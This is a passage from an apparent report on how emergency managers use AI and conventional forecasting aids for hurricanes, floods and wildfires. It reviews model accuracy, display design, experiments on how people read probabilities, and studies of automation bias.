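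Maier-Gerber and colleagues trained a second program to predict the first one's errors and subtract them. On storms from 2025, which were not in its training data, it reduced the average shortfall from 29 knots to about 2. For storms that strengthened by at least 30 knots in a day, the typical error fell from around 70 knots to about 23, still large enough to put a hurricane in the wrong category. The correction covers only the single forecast. ECMWF has not yet trained it for the AI ensemble, and Lowry advised readers to remain wary of that ensemble's intensity forecasts this season.

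The best model also has difficulty predicting sudden strengthening. Local 10 reported that in 2025 DeepMind's ensemble was the best of its type at predicting it two to three days ahead but struggled at shorter lead times. The *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) reports that the official intensity forecast for Hurricane Melissa beat every model at nearly every lead time.

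Even an accurate model can produce unsteady forecasts. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track errors were well below those of any other forecast, Lowry reports, but its early forecasts shifted far more than the official one. The Center's forecasters deliberately move their track in small steps, accepting some loss of accuracy to keep it steady. If a county needs two days to clear its coast, a track that swings away and back could lead it to call off an evacuation and then leave too little time to restart it.

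### Rivers, with and without gauges

ECMWF tested its learned river model, AIFL, at 2,003 river gauges, using data from 2021 to 2024. It measured how well forecast flow matched measured flow with a standard score, the Kling-Gupta efficiency, on which 1 is perfect. The median river scored 0.66 when the model used rain forecasts made one day ahead, and 0.22 when they were made ten days ahead. Beyond five days, the model did worse at the typical river, on a related measure, than forecasting that river's average flow every day.

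Floods have little effect on those averages, so ECMWF scored them separately. A ten-year flood is one that a river reaches about once in ten years. AIFL tends to forecast peaks that are too low, so ECMWF recommends comparing AIFL's forecasts with flood levels calculated from the model's own past output. The table also gives results for alerts based on flood levels from the gauge's records.

| Size of flood | Caught, using the model's own flood levels | Alerts that were false | Caught, using measured flood levels | Alerts that were false |
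|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-year | 39% | 15% | 50% | 58% |
| 5-year | 14% | 14% | 35% | 63% |
| 10-year | 0% | 0% | 25% | 71% |
| 20-year | 0% | 0% | 0% | 88% |

On its website, ECMWF reports that the flood forecasting model AIFL raises "zero false alarms" but in exchange misses some floods, particularly the rarest. However, the detailed results include false alarms for common floods. For ten-year floods, the false alarm rate and the detection rate are both zero, as they would be for a model that never raised an alert.

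The figures for the rarest floods are unreliable. With measured flood levels, 12% of the 20-year alerts were correct, yet the model detected no 20-year floods, and both can't be true of a single set of counts. The paper's conclusion gives a different figure again, that AIFL detected about a third of 50-year floods. The scoring was also strict. A flood that was forecast for Tuesday but came on Wednesday counted as a miss, though the warning would still have been useful to a county. Even so, detection falls steadily under both methods as floods get rarer, much as the weather models do worst on the most extreme records.

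A flood's apparent severity also depends on which flood levels the developer uses. During Storm Henk in January 2024, AIFL forecast a flow of 55.5 cubic metres a second for a small Belgian river one day ahead, and the river reached 56.5. A flow of that size was about a five-year flood by the gauge's records but at least a 20-year flood by the model's own. An official who saw only "20-year flood" would have prepared for much more water than the model had predicted.

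Google's river model did slightly better than AIFL at the 1,218 gauges where ECMWF could compare them, with a median score of 0.68 against 0.64. AIFL did very badly at 125 of those gauges. Google's model also did badly at 44 of the 125, or about a third, so a second AI model would have helped at the majority of the 125 but not at all of them.

Forecasts for rivers without gauges are harder to assess because there are no measurements to compare them with. Developers can leave some gauges out of a model's training data and then test its forecasts against them, as if those rivers had no gauges. ECMWF did this for only 50 rivers, which is too few for a firm conclusion, and ran its main test on rivers with gauges.

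Google Research's *Our Models* states that learned models are significantly more reliable than other types on ungauged rivers because they can apply what they learned on one river to another. It also reports that an earlier version of Google's model, forecasting five days ahead, was at least as reliable as the same-day estimates of GloFAS, a global flood system that uses a conventional river model. That comparison covered floods up to the size expected once every ten years on average. These results are averages reported by the model's developer. They are a good reason to consult the model where no better forecast exists, but they can't rule out a persistent error on a particular river.

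AIFL did worst in dry regions, where a river may carry almost no water for months and then rise sharply. ECMWF's test included more large rivers than small ones, so it gives less evidence about the creeks that flood fastest.

### Why fire forecasts are harder to score

A conventional fire spread program usually calculates how far a fire would go if nobody fought it. When crews stop the fire at a road, the forecast looks too large, though it may have been right about the unfought fire. A machine-learning model may instead predict too little spread when every crew is busy elsewhere, because crews fought most of the fires in its training data. In both cases, accuracy measured on well-staffed fires may not apply to a fire that escapes control.

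Both types also depend on a wind forecast. If that comes from an AI weather model, the findings of Zhang and colleagues suggest that it will underestimate record winds. Fires spread faster in stronger wind, so the map would show too small a fire on the most dangerous day. The spread program itself could be working perfectly, and its own test results would not show the problem.

### Signs that a forecast may fail

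Some of these failures have signs that a manager or analyst could spot before acting on the forecast.

| Failure mode | Where it occurs | Sign a user could see in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather comes out too mild | The AI weather models that Zhang and colleagues tested | The forecast is close to the local record for the month, or a physics-based model goes well beyond it. |
| The storm is in the right place but its winds are too weak | ECMWF's AI weather model in 2025 | The model's wind speed for the present hour is already below the measured one. |
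| The forecast jumps from run to run | DeepMind's early forecasts for Hurricane Lowell | The last few runs put the storm in different places. |
| A rare flood is missing from the forecast | AIFL, for floods of ten-year size and above | A gauge upstream is near its highest level on record while the forecast stays moderate. |
| A river forecast starts from a bad rain forecast | AIFL's forecast of 27 December, a week before the Storm Henk flood | Newer forecasts or rain gauges show much more rain than the river model used. |
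| The cause of the flood is outside the model | Google's flash flood model, which doesn't cover dam or levee failures | The dam's operator reports a problem. |
| The fire outruns the map | Spread maps that use too weak a wind | The fire has already passed the line that the map gives for this hour. |

The signs are inferences from how the models work and where they have failed, so an agency should test them on its own past events before relying on them. Most require comparing the aid's output with an outside source, such as a gauge or a second model. A one-person office may not have time for that during a flood, but software could run several of these comparisons automatically and display a warning when one fails.

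### The middle of the forecast on Flood Hub

Researchers need experiments and observation to find out whether people will follow a model and how a tired duty officer will read its screen at night, because they can't infer either from the model's accuracy or the screen's design. But they can tell from the design what information is missing, and officers can't use a probability that the screen doesn't show.

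Google's river model calculates a range of possible flows for each of the next seven days and the probability of each flow. The graph on Flood Hub shows only the median, the flow that the river has an even chance of exceeding. When the line stays below the danger level, the reader can tell only that the forecast chance of passing that level is below 50%, whether it is 2% or 45%.

That is enough for the warehouse, whose threshold is 50%, but not for the town, which should act at 5%. The town needs to know the flow that the river has a 5% chance of exceeding. The model can calculate this, but the graph doesn't show it. The omission matters more because Google designed the model's range to extend further upwards than downwards, since rivers can rise far above a central estimate.

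Google began publishing flash flood forecasts in 150 countries in March 2026 (Wittenberg, 2026, *Google uses news reports, AI to forecast flash flooding*). Its model calculates the probability of a flash flood within 24 hours in a square 20 kilometres on each side. That is about 150 square miles, so a manager can't work out which underpass to close from even a high probability.

Few instruments record flash floods away from rivers, so Google used its Gemini language model to extract past floods from news reports. The dataset contains 2.6 million events, according to Google Research's *Flood forecasting resources*. It omits floods that no journalist covered, so forecast probabilities may be too low in places with little local news. A test against the same dataset would not detect this.

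By default, Flood Hub shows only gauges whose forecasts meet Google's quality standard, according to *Google Flood Hub*, a guide by the investigative journalism group Bellingcat. Users can switch on the others.

Google Research has changed the notice that comes with the extra gauges. In 2024, it warned that the view included places "where the model wasn't verified". By 2025, the notice mentioned "varying levels of confidence" and added that some gauges might be more accurate than others. The newer wording gives a manager less to act on because it is true of any set of gauges, whereas a manager could tell from the older wording that a check was missing.

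The NZ Herald quoted a more general disclaimer that people should not use Flood Hub as their only source in an emergency. This is sound advice, but it is the same for every gauge, so users can't learn from it which of Google's gauges have more reliable forecasts.

### A thousand storm tracks

Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center can view AI ensembles on a map, with one line for each possible storm track. A National Weather Service image of the Center's experimental display shows DeepMind's tracks in orange and those of NOAA's AI ensemble in yellow. A forecaster can see at a glance whether the two systems agree and how widely each one's tracks spread.

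DeepMind's ensemble grew from 50 members in 2025 to as many as 1,000 in 2026. Suppose the model gives a 1% chance that a storm will turn towards a certain city. With 50 members, there is a 60% chance that no track shows the turn. With 1,000, about ten tracks should show it. Those ten are easy to overlook among 990 others, so a larger ensemble helps most when software counts the members that show the turn and displays the result as a number.

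Google and NOAA are experimenting with using the 1,000 members to calculate the probability of damaging wind at each place. A manager can compare this probability directly with an action threshold, but it still needs checking against past storms.

The Center already publishes such a check for its official outlook, in which forecasters state the chance that a patch of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone. In the Atlantic in 2025, the two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated, but in the seven-day outlook, storms formed more often than forecast when the stated chance was between 10% and 30%. This error is small for most readers, but it falls in the range where an emergency manager who acts on low probabilities has to decide whether to act.

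### One colour for several risks

The Flood Guidance Statement for England and Wales is mainly the work of human forecasters, but AI developers could learn from its design. Each day it rates the flood risk in every local authority area for the next five days. Forecasters choose one of four levels of likelihood and one of four levels of impact, according to the Flood Forecasting Centre's user guide, *Flood Guidance Statement*. A grid gives each of the sixteen combinations a colour from green to red.

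The impact levels describe consequences officials can picture. "Minor" includes local flooding of roads and individual properties, while "severe" includes danger to life and communities being cut off. This avoids the trouble that the term "storm surge" caused before Typhoon Haiyan.

The colours lose much of this information. Yellow covers five of the sixteen squares, including a medium likelihood of minor flooding and a very low likelihood of severe flooding. A council might put out road signs in the first case and check how it would evacuate a care home in the second. The guide therefore tells users to look at the combination of likelihood and impact instead of the overall colour, but the front page opens with five maps of the colours.

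The statement gives likelihood in words, from "possible but not expected" to "expected", and the guide attaches no percentages to them. An official whose threshold for acting is 5% can't tell whether "very low" is above or below it. The statement also describes a reasonable worst case, so floods will often turn out milder than forecast. The guide states this openly, which matters because an official who didn't know it might conclude after a few mild floods that the forecasters exaggerate. Anyone who is unsure can phone a forecaster at the Centre at any hour.

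### Fire probability maps

US federal fire agencies use the Wildland Fire Decision Support System (WFDSS) to analyse large fires and record decisions about them. Its program for longer forecasts, FSPro, uses coloured bands to show the share of simulated fires that reach each place within a set number of days.

A house in the 20% band of a seven-day map has a one-in-five chance, according to the model, of burning at some point that week, whether tomorrow or on the last day. The bands don't show when the fire will arrive, although they look like the outlines of a fire growing from its present position. A commander whose only road out takes four hours to clear also needs an arrival time, which comes from a different kind of analysis. The simulations generally leave out the work of fire crews, so the map is better at showing where crews are needed than at predicting where the fire will stop.

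### No forecast, or no flood?

Several of these systems make it hard to tell whether a blank area on the map means that the model predicts no flood, which is reassuring, or that there is no forecast, which should prompt a phone call.

On Flood Hub's default map, a river may lack a marker because it has no gauge or because Google hides the gauge as unreliable. The page for an individual gauge can also be unclear. The page for one river gauge, Google Research's *GRDC 6139830*, is clearly labeled "No forecast", but the sentence below the label is "No flooding data found for this location." A hurried reader could take that sentence to mean that Google had looked for flooding and found none. The page gives no reason for the missing forecast and no time when one might return.

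The same problem can occur in agencies' own software, because agencies can load Google's forecasts into it. By default, a search of an area leaves out gauges that Google has not verified, according to Google's *Method*, a page for programmers. It also returns only gauges inside the area. A search of one county would therefore miss a flood warning from a gauge a mile upstream in the next county, even if the water is heading for a town in the county searched.

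Labels can also mislead. Google's *REST Resource* explains that a gauge counts as "quality verified" if its model has passed Google's checks or if it has no model. A separate field records whether a model exists. A programmer who read only the "quality verified" field could put a green tick beside a gauge that has no model to produce a forecast.

Google's flash flood forecasts cover only squares with roughly 40,000 people or more, according to *How does the Urban Flash Flood Model Work?*. Cotulla, with about 7,500 people, would fall far short. Flood Hub has a map of the areas it covers, so a county can check in advance whether it is included. An official who hasn't checked may take the absence of a warning to mean that no flash flood is expected.

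Uncoloured ground on a WFDSS map may be ground that few or none of the simulated fires reached, or it may lie outside the area the analyst chose to model. Even a dangerous fire has no map if nobody has run the program for it.

Many models finish too late for the forecast they should inform, so the Hurricane Center takes a model's previous run, which may be up to 12 hours old, and shifts it to match the storm's current position and strength. If a model has no recent enough run, the Center leaves it out. Some AI models were not consistently available on time in 2025. Forecasters know that the Center reuses old runs, but an emergency manager looking at a set of model tracks would need to see when each run began.

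Publishing every day is the simplest way to let officials distinguish a low-risk forecast from a missing one. The Flood Forecasting Centre issues its Flood Guidance Statement by 11 a.m. each day, even when the risk is very low everywhere, and each statement gives the time of the next. An official who has received a green statement knows that forecasters have assessed the risk and expect little flooding. If no statement has arrived by noon, the delivery has failed.

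That only works for people who receive it every day. The statement appears on Resilience Direct, another of its channels, only when the risk is yellow or higher, and some time after its release. An official who relies on that site and finds nothing new can't tell whether the day is green or the warning is late. The Centre recommends email or the Met Office's Hazard Manager service to those who need the statement at once, and advises email users to sign up for every risk level, including green.

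## Experiments on how to present probability

A probability helps only if readers use it sensibly. Researchers test this by showing people the same forecast in different forms and comparing their decisions, though some experiments record only which form people prefer. Most of the experiments use students or members of the public. A few use officials who make emergency decisions as part of their job.

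### One flood, two descriptions

In one such study, researchers emailed an online questionnaire to county emergency managers across the United States. It reached about 1,349 of them, and 316 took part. Two thirds had at least ten years' experience, and three quarters worked in places that had flooded in the previous decade. Only 14% came from the South, which has 45% of the country's counties. Software randomly assigned the managers to groups that read different versions of short imaginary cases.

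One case concerned a flood that threatened 100 houses. A group of 83 managers chose between a plan that would certainly lose 75 houses and a plan with a 75% chance of losing all 100 and a 25% chance of losing none. Of these managers, 89% chose the gamble. Another 84 managers had the same choice described as saving 25 houses for certain or taking a 25% chance of saving all 100, and only 42% of them chose the gamble.

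Both plans lose 75 houses on average, so the cost-loss rule favours neither. Rewording the plans shouldn't change which one managers choose, but here it did for nearly half of them. Psychologists call this a framing effect. It matters for floods because a forecast usually presents a choice between a certain loss now and the chance of a larger one later. Managers who gamble when a choice is framed as losses will tend to wait.

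The way the researchers wrote the probability also affected the managers' responses. They gave 61 managers a long-range forecast with a "1 out of every 10" chance of a destructive flood, and gave 60 others the same forecast with the probability written as 0.1. In the first group, 68% were likely to activate a costly emergency plan, compared with 43% in the second. The size of this gap is uncertain because a summary table in the published study gives 30% and 22% for what appears to be the same comparison. Few forecasting aids display probabilities as decimals, and "10%" might have produced a different result.

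Neighbouring counties' decisions strongly influenced managers. Given the same forecast, 51% of managers were very likely to activate their plans when they learned that nearby counties had done so, compared with 14% when they learned that nearby counties had decided against it. Following a neighbour can be sensible because the neighbour may have other information, but the neighbour's decision adds little evidence if both counties use the same forecasting aid. One bad forecast could then mislead several counties, with each taking the others' decisions as confirmation.

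The managers worried far more about missing a flood than about preparing for one that never came. Among those asked to imagine missing a flood, 27% said they would be extremely concerned for their jobs, compared with 3% of those asked to imagine preparing needlessly. Earlier experiments, many with students, had mostly found that people regret a harmful action more than a harmful failure to act. Students' responses may therefore be a poor guide to how county officials weigh the two mistakes.

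The last case tested outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how things turned out. Managers from three imaginary counties received a flood forecast, compared it with a past flood and activated an emergency plan before the flood came. Two groups of 45 respondents judged the same decision, made with the same information, but were told of different outcomes. When told that damage was minimal, 98% rated the decision process better than average, compared with 80% when told that damage was very bad. The share who thought the decision would improve the managers' reputations was 91% in the first group and 58% in the second. A reviewer who wanted to judge only the decision would have to do so without knowing how much damage the flood caused.

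The managers answered a questionnaire, with no deadline and no forecaster to phone. Their answers show that experience doesn't protect managers from the effects of wording, but they can't show how large those effects would be during a flood.

### Four months of icy roads

The most detailed tests of numerical forecasts use a computer game. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes a version in which 304 psychology students at the University of Washington ran a company that kept a town's roads free of ice. *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) reported this line of work earlier.

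The game lasted 120 simulated days. Each day the students saw a forecast of the overnight low and either spent $1,000 on salt or risked a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. By the cost-loss rule, salting was worth the cost when the chance of freezing was 17% or more.

Some students saw only the expected temperature. Others also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as the number of "days like this" out of 100. A fourth group saw the temperature and a computer-generated instruction to salt or not, based on the 17% threshold. The forecasts were off by an average of 3.3°F for half the game and 6.5°F for the other half.

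| What students saw | Average daily cost above the best strategy, accurate forecasts | The same, inaccurate forecasts | Salted when the chance was only 10–16% | Didn't salt when the chance was 17–23% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 30% | 51% |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 | 22% | 51% |
| Temperature and percentage | $91 | $355 | 10% | 65% |
| Temperature and days out of 100 | $89 | $320 | 21% | 54% |

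Students who saw a probability made better decisions overall, and their results worsened less when the forecasts became less accurate. They also trusted the forecasts more. LeClerc suggests that a miss looks less like a mistake when the forecast included a chance of that outcome. The percentage and the count of days worked about equally well, whereas the decimal and the ratio produced different results in the managers' survey.

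These results come from the 150 students who began with the accurate forecasts. For the 134 who began with the inaccurate ones, the format made no significant difference to decisions or trust, and their trust remained lower even after the forecasts improved. If an aid's forecasts are inaccurate when an agency introduces it, adding probabilities may not restore trust.

*Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* (Joslyn, 2021) reports that, in a wider set of experiments, numerical estimates helped users tell when precautions were needed, and that this benefit didn't depend on higher education.

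### Trouble with low probabilities

The last column of the table is worrying for emergency managers, whose thresholds for acting are often low. Overall, students who saw a probability salted less often than the others when the chance of freezing was below 17%, and more often when it was above. But when the chance was between 17% and 23%, where salting was barely worth its cost, students who saw a percentage left the roads untreated more often than students who saw only a temperature.

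They may have understood "20%" but thought it was low. The screen did not show that 17% was enough to justify salting. When LeClerc asked for their strategies, only 2 of 226 students described comparing the cost of salt with the penalty. Among those who gave a percentage at which they started salting, the average was 31%.

The prize rules probably encouraged this. Students won cash only if they finished with more money than salting every night would have left them, and they lost nothing of their own if they did badly, so they had to gamble to win. Gambling was still bad for the company, because salting every night without reading a forecast would have cost less on average than any group's decisions. Emergency managers have nearly the opposite incentive, because they fear missing a flood.

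Students also under-reacted in a hurricane experiment whose published summary mentions no such prize. In *Strike probability judgments and protective action recommendations in a dynamic hurricane tracking task* (Wu, Lindell and Prater, 2015), students played county emergency managers during four storms, and 80 completed the task. The materials included estimates of how long two Gulf Coast counties would take to evacuate. The students' estimates of where a storm would strike were mostly reasonable. As the storm approached land, the estimates rose for cities in its path and generally fell for others, although the probabilities for separate cities added up to more than 100%. But the students did not know what level of danger called for action, and they recommended too few protective actions, particularly evacuations.

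An aid could supply that missing step by showing the probability next to the county's own threshold, such as "flood chance 8%, your barrier threshold 5%". Neither experiment tested such a display, so it is only a reasonable idea to test next.

*Risk Preferences in Strategic Wildfire Decision Making* (Wibbenmeyer et al., 2013) asked US federal fire managers to choose between strategies for hypothetical fires that differed in the likelihood and severity of damage. Their choices suggested that managers may commit too many resources when damage is unlikely or would be small. Their response to a change in probability also depended on whether the probability was close to 0 or 100%. Managers using a fire probability map may therefore send more crews to the outermost, lowest-probability band than the risk there justifies.

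Wilson and colleagues (2011), in *Managing Wildfire Events*, found the framing effect among 206 Forest Service staff with authority over how to manage a fire. They chose the safe option more often when the wording described gains. They also tended to reduce immediate risk even if that meant more risk later, and those who usually put fires out tended to choose suppression again. A better probability display may have little effect on a commander who decides mostly by habit.

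The students waited too long, but the fire managers sent more than they needed to, so a designer can't assume that people always underrate a low probability. The stakes and the likely blame seem to matter as much as the probability itself, and both are hard to reproduce in a psychology laboratory.

### Advice and false alarms

People may not know how to act on a 20% chance, but replacing the probability with an instruction worked badly in the road-salting game. Although the computer's advice was correct by the cost-loss rule, students who received it without a probability did not do statistically significantly better than students who saw only a temperature. They followed the advice for an average of three days before abandoning it. Nearly 60% of the computer's instructions to salt came before nights that stayed above freezing, and students probably felt they were wasting money.

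In an experiment with 164 new students, LeClerc tested two explanations of the advice. One gave the calculation behind it, and the other explained why following it would give better results in the long run even if it turned out badly on some nights. Neither explanation improved results or trust, though students who received advice made slightly fewer wrong choices near the threshold than students who received none.

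Adding a probability to the advice helped. In a third experiment, with 170 students, the average daily cost was $1,034 with advice and a percentage, $1,054 with advice and a count of days, and $1,121 with the temperature alone. LeClerc concludes that the combination keeps the strengths of both, including more caution at low probabilities. The claim about caution is doubtful, because when the chance of freezing was 17–23%, students with advice and a percentage failed to salt 60% of the time, against 55% for those with neither.

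*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* describes a similar game in which players received forecasts with probabilities, recommendations or both. Probabilities got players to take the protective action more often than firm recommendations did, because the recommendations conveyed false certainty, so false alarms undermined them more. Combining the two kept most of the benefits of each. Explaining how the risk led to the recommendation was again a poor substitute for stating the risk.

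LeClerc then varied how often the computer raised false alarms, in work published as *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015). According to the dissertation, the penalty was $5,000, so the right threshold for salting was 20%. The computer recommended salting at a 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% chance of freezing, depending on the group. At the 10% threshold, 68% of its recommendations to salt proved unnecessary, compared with 53% at the 40% threshold. The analysis covered 354 students.

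Students who received the most false alarms made the worst decisions. But raising the warning threshold from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on costs, trust or willingness to follow the advice. Keeping the threshold at 20% and showing the probability cut the average daily cost from $1,050 to $991, and students followed the advice more. In this game, showing the probability with the correct threshold worked better than warning less often, which Roulston and Smith had suggested authorities might do to keep the public's trust.

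The test was mild because even the version that raised the fewest alarms was wrong more than half the time. A false alarm also cost only $1,000 of imaginary money, whereas an unnecessary evacuation can mean two nights in a shelter. Evidence from real hurricanes is mixed. LeClerc cites field studies in which past false alarms discouraged some residents from leaving, and others in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily said they would evacuate again.

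People can also lose trust in forecasts that change, as the early tracks for Hurricane Lowell did. For a dissertation supervised by Joslyn, Burgeno ran four experiments comparing how much trust is damaged when forecasts change and when they are wrong. Participants used a series of snow forecasts to decide whether to close schools. In *Flash flood knowledge and uncertainty communication in warnings*, Heinrich, Mooney and colleagues (2026) interpret later research by Burgeno and Joslyn, among others, as evidence that giving numerical probabilities reduces both kinds of damage.

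### "Likely" and "possible"

Many agencies still express likelihood in words. Heinrich and colleagues tested two of these words, "likely" and "possible", in a survey of 1,235 Australians, including 380 current or former emergency services workers and volunteers. Each respondent read two short warnings that heavy rain was either "likely" or "possible" and might lead to flash flooding, then estimated the chance of heavy rain or of flash flooding as a percentage.

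For heavy rain, the average estimate was 73% when the warning used "likely" and 69% when it used "possible". For flash flooding, the averages were 55% and 51%. The choice of word changed the average by about four points, while individual answers ranged from 0 to 100%.

The World Meteorological Organization recommends "likely" for a chance of 70–89% and "possible" for 30–44%. On these figures, if a forecaster followed that guidance and wrote "possible" for a 40% chance of heavy rain, the average reader would expect a chance of almost 70%. Another international standard, the Common Alerting Protocol, defines the words differently, with the boundary between them at about 50%.

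Heinrich and colleagues did not report the practitioners' readings of the two words separately. The answers to their other questions give little reason to expect that practitioners understood the words much better than the public did. On four questions about flash floods, practitioners averaged 1.15 fully correct answers and the public averaged 0.97. In each group, 28% fully understood the Bureau of Meteorology's distinction between "heavy" and "intense" rain. However, the practitioners were more confident in their answers.

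The sample was not representative, since the researchers recruited largely through the Bureau's networks. The survey measured how people read a warning, but not what they would do about it. The researchers' recommendation to print defined percentages beside the words is sensible, but they didn't test it.

### One river, nine displays

Suppose a river has a 20% chance of passing its 15-foot flood stage tomorrow. A forecasting aid could show this in at least nine ways.

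| Format | What the screen shows | A likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Single value | "Crest 13 feet" | Readers know it may be wrong but have to guess by how much. |
| Percentage | "20% chance of flooding" | It looks too low to act on, even for someone whose threshold is 5%. |
| Frequency | "Floods on 20 of 100 days like this" | It may feel more serious than the equivalent probability. |
| Word | "Flooding is possible" | Some readers think of 30% and others of 80%. |
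| Word and number | "Flooding is possible (20%)" | A reader may go by the word when the two seem to disagree. |
| One-sided probability | "More than a 10% chance of flooding" | Readers may think the risk is rising. |
| Interval | "80% chance of a crest between 10 and 16 feet" | A reader may take 16 feet as the highest the river can go. |
| Ensemble lines | 50 curves, ten of which pass 15 feet | The ten high curves are easy to overlook among the others. |
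| Map | Shading over land with at least a 20% chance of flooding | The edge looks like a line between danger and safety. |

The first four rows are based on the experiments with managers, students and the Australian sample. *Uncertainty in three dimensions*, by Jean, Boucher and colleagues, reviews the research behind the rows on one-sided probabilities and maps. The remaining misreadings are plausible inferences that still need testing. The table can't be used to rank the formats because the evidence comes from different readers and hazards.

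Some evidence suggests that format matters less than the debate about it implies. In an experiment with forecasts of ice thickness, different displays of the same uncertainty had no consistent effect on people's decisions, though they changed how much uncertainty people inferred. Experts made more economically rational decisions than non-experts and assumed that the forecasts were less certain. A display that confuses students might therefore cause fewer problems for a trained fire behavior analyst, but a part-time county director may respond more like the students.

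Jean and colleagues describe one study which found that three groups of forecast users all valued the probability of passing a threshold. Some also liked to see the levels that correspond to given probabilities, while others found these useless. Jean and colleagues also describe a study that proposed giving an interval because it helps people understand the likely range. For someone managing a flood barrier, an interval gives the probability of passing the critical level only if one end of the interval falls at that level.

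### Maps

A map has to show where the danger is as well as how likely it is, and readers draw conclusions from its shapes. The standard US tornado warning is an outline with no probabilities inside it. When participants in one experiment saw only the outline, they judged a strike most likely at its centre. When the researchers added a radar image of the storm to the same outline, participants judged the edge nearest the storm to be just as dangerous as the centre. A flood map may likewise need to include the river and the upstream gauge, so that readers can see where the threat is coming from.

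Probabilities inside the outline also help. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* (Qin, Joslyn and colleagues, 2024) compared the plain outline with five versions that gave the likelihood of a tornado, two in colour and three with numbers alone. In two experiments on warnings for the public, the versions with probabilities helped people understand the likelihood more accurately and raised their trust. These results may apply less to evacuation decisions, because tornadoes give people only minutes to decide and few emergency managers evacuate a town for one.

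Flood maps have to convey water depth as well as probability. Jean and colleagues describe US research in which residents of two hurricane-prone communities didn't connect the shades of blue on a predicted flood map with the depth of the water. In related work, emergency officials responded well to a graph that used blue shading to show which water levels were more or less probable, but members of the public said they couldn't understand it. A county may therefore need different displays for its emergency office and its public website.

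Jean and colleagues consulted 140 people in Québec, including provincial officials, municipal emergency staff, farmers and residents. In interviews that lasted two to three hours, they showed each person four versions of the same probabilistic flood map and asked about colours, wording and the display of uncertainty. This large study recorded what users said they wanted, but didn't measure whether they would make the right decisions with the maps, such as which roads to close.

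Professionals may prefer flood maps that leave out uncertainty. Ash, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Flood Risk Uncertainty for Decision-Making in Aotearoa-New Zealand*, showed several kinds of flood map to staff of regional councils, national response agencies and private companies. The participants rated ordinary maps of depth and extent more useful than maps of confidence or of the probability that flooding would exceed a given level. They also wanted to see land use, building types and likely repair costs. The maps were for assessing future flood risk, and people may want different information while a river is rising. But a supplier who designed a screen from these ratings alone might leave out the probability that a town needs to make decisions about its flood barrier.

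A probability map can mislead even a reader who understands it perfectly if its percentages leave out some sources of error. Jean and colleagues explain that the probabilities in the Québec system account only for uncertainty in the river flow forecast. The second model, which converts flow into flood depth and extent, uses fixed settings for things such as channel roughness. If those settings are wrong, a street in the 10% zone could face a much higher chance of flooding, and changing the map's colours would not show this. The legend should therefore name the sources of error that the percentages omit.

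## Experiments on automation bias, displayed confidence and abstention

A manager who reads a flood map correctly still has to decide whether to believe it. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied that decision by giving people an aid that is usually right, making it fail at chosen moments, and counting how often they notice.

### An aid that failed 12 times in 100

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared the errors people made in a simulated flight task with and without a computerised aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment.

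Eighty students each used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. They had to press one button whenever the map showed their aircraft passing a marked point, and another if a gauge's needle entered the red. Half the students also had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told those students that the map and gauges were always accurate but the aid was not.

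Each student faced 100 events. The aid announced 88 of them correctly, gave no message for six and gave a wrong instruction on six.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no message | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

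Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce (omission errors), while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions (commission errors), although the map or gauges on the same screen contradicted them. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six wrong instructions.

Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it. According to the published abstract, people without the aid outperformed those who had it, but that is true only of the 12 events on which the aid failed. The students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses where it was right and about six fewer where it failed. The aid was therefore worth having unless a mistake on one of those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on one of the others. With a flood forecasting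 aid, the mistakes could easily be that harmful. AIFL, the European river model, is more likely to miss rarer floods, and rare floods do the most damage.

On average, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that it had announced 81% of events when it had announced 94%. A manager may likewise know that a forecast can be wrong and still not check it. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the map and gauges made more omission errors and more commission errors.

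### Why people don't check

Skitka tested whether adding a second person reduces errors, using 144 more students, 48 of whom worked alone and the rest in pairs. The pairs made no fewer errors than the people working alone. The second member of each pair also had to complete a sheet of multiplication problems, much as a duty officer might have to answer phones.

Skitka also added the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions for half the students, which made no difference. Telling students that they must verify every instruction had no significant effect either. Training that explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them did help. Students with that training followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 for those with ordinary training. But they missed just as many unannounced events. When the aid doesn't announce an event, even a trained person has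 no instruction to check.

People might follow a computer's wrong instruction because they never look at the gauges, or because they look and believe the computer instead. To separate these explanations, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which a computer indicated a fire in one engine of an aircraft and the gauges indicated a failure in the other. The scenario included the reliability of each source. Students usually chose the more reliable one, and on average they showed no preference for the computer. This suggests that people follow wrong instructions mainly because they don't check the gauges, though other experiments suggest that some people do look at a contradictory reading and then discount it or fail to take it in.

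A forecasting aid could reduce the need to look elsewhere by showing the latest upstream gauge reading beside its forecast. But the students in the written scenario had no other tasks, so a busy manager may benefit less from seeing the two together.

Professional experience doesn't eliminate automation bias. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the cockpit display gave a false engine fire message. Researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Almost all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

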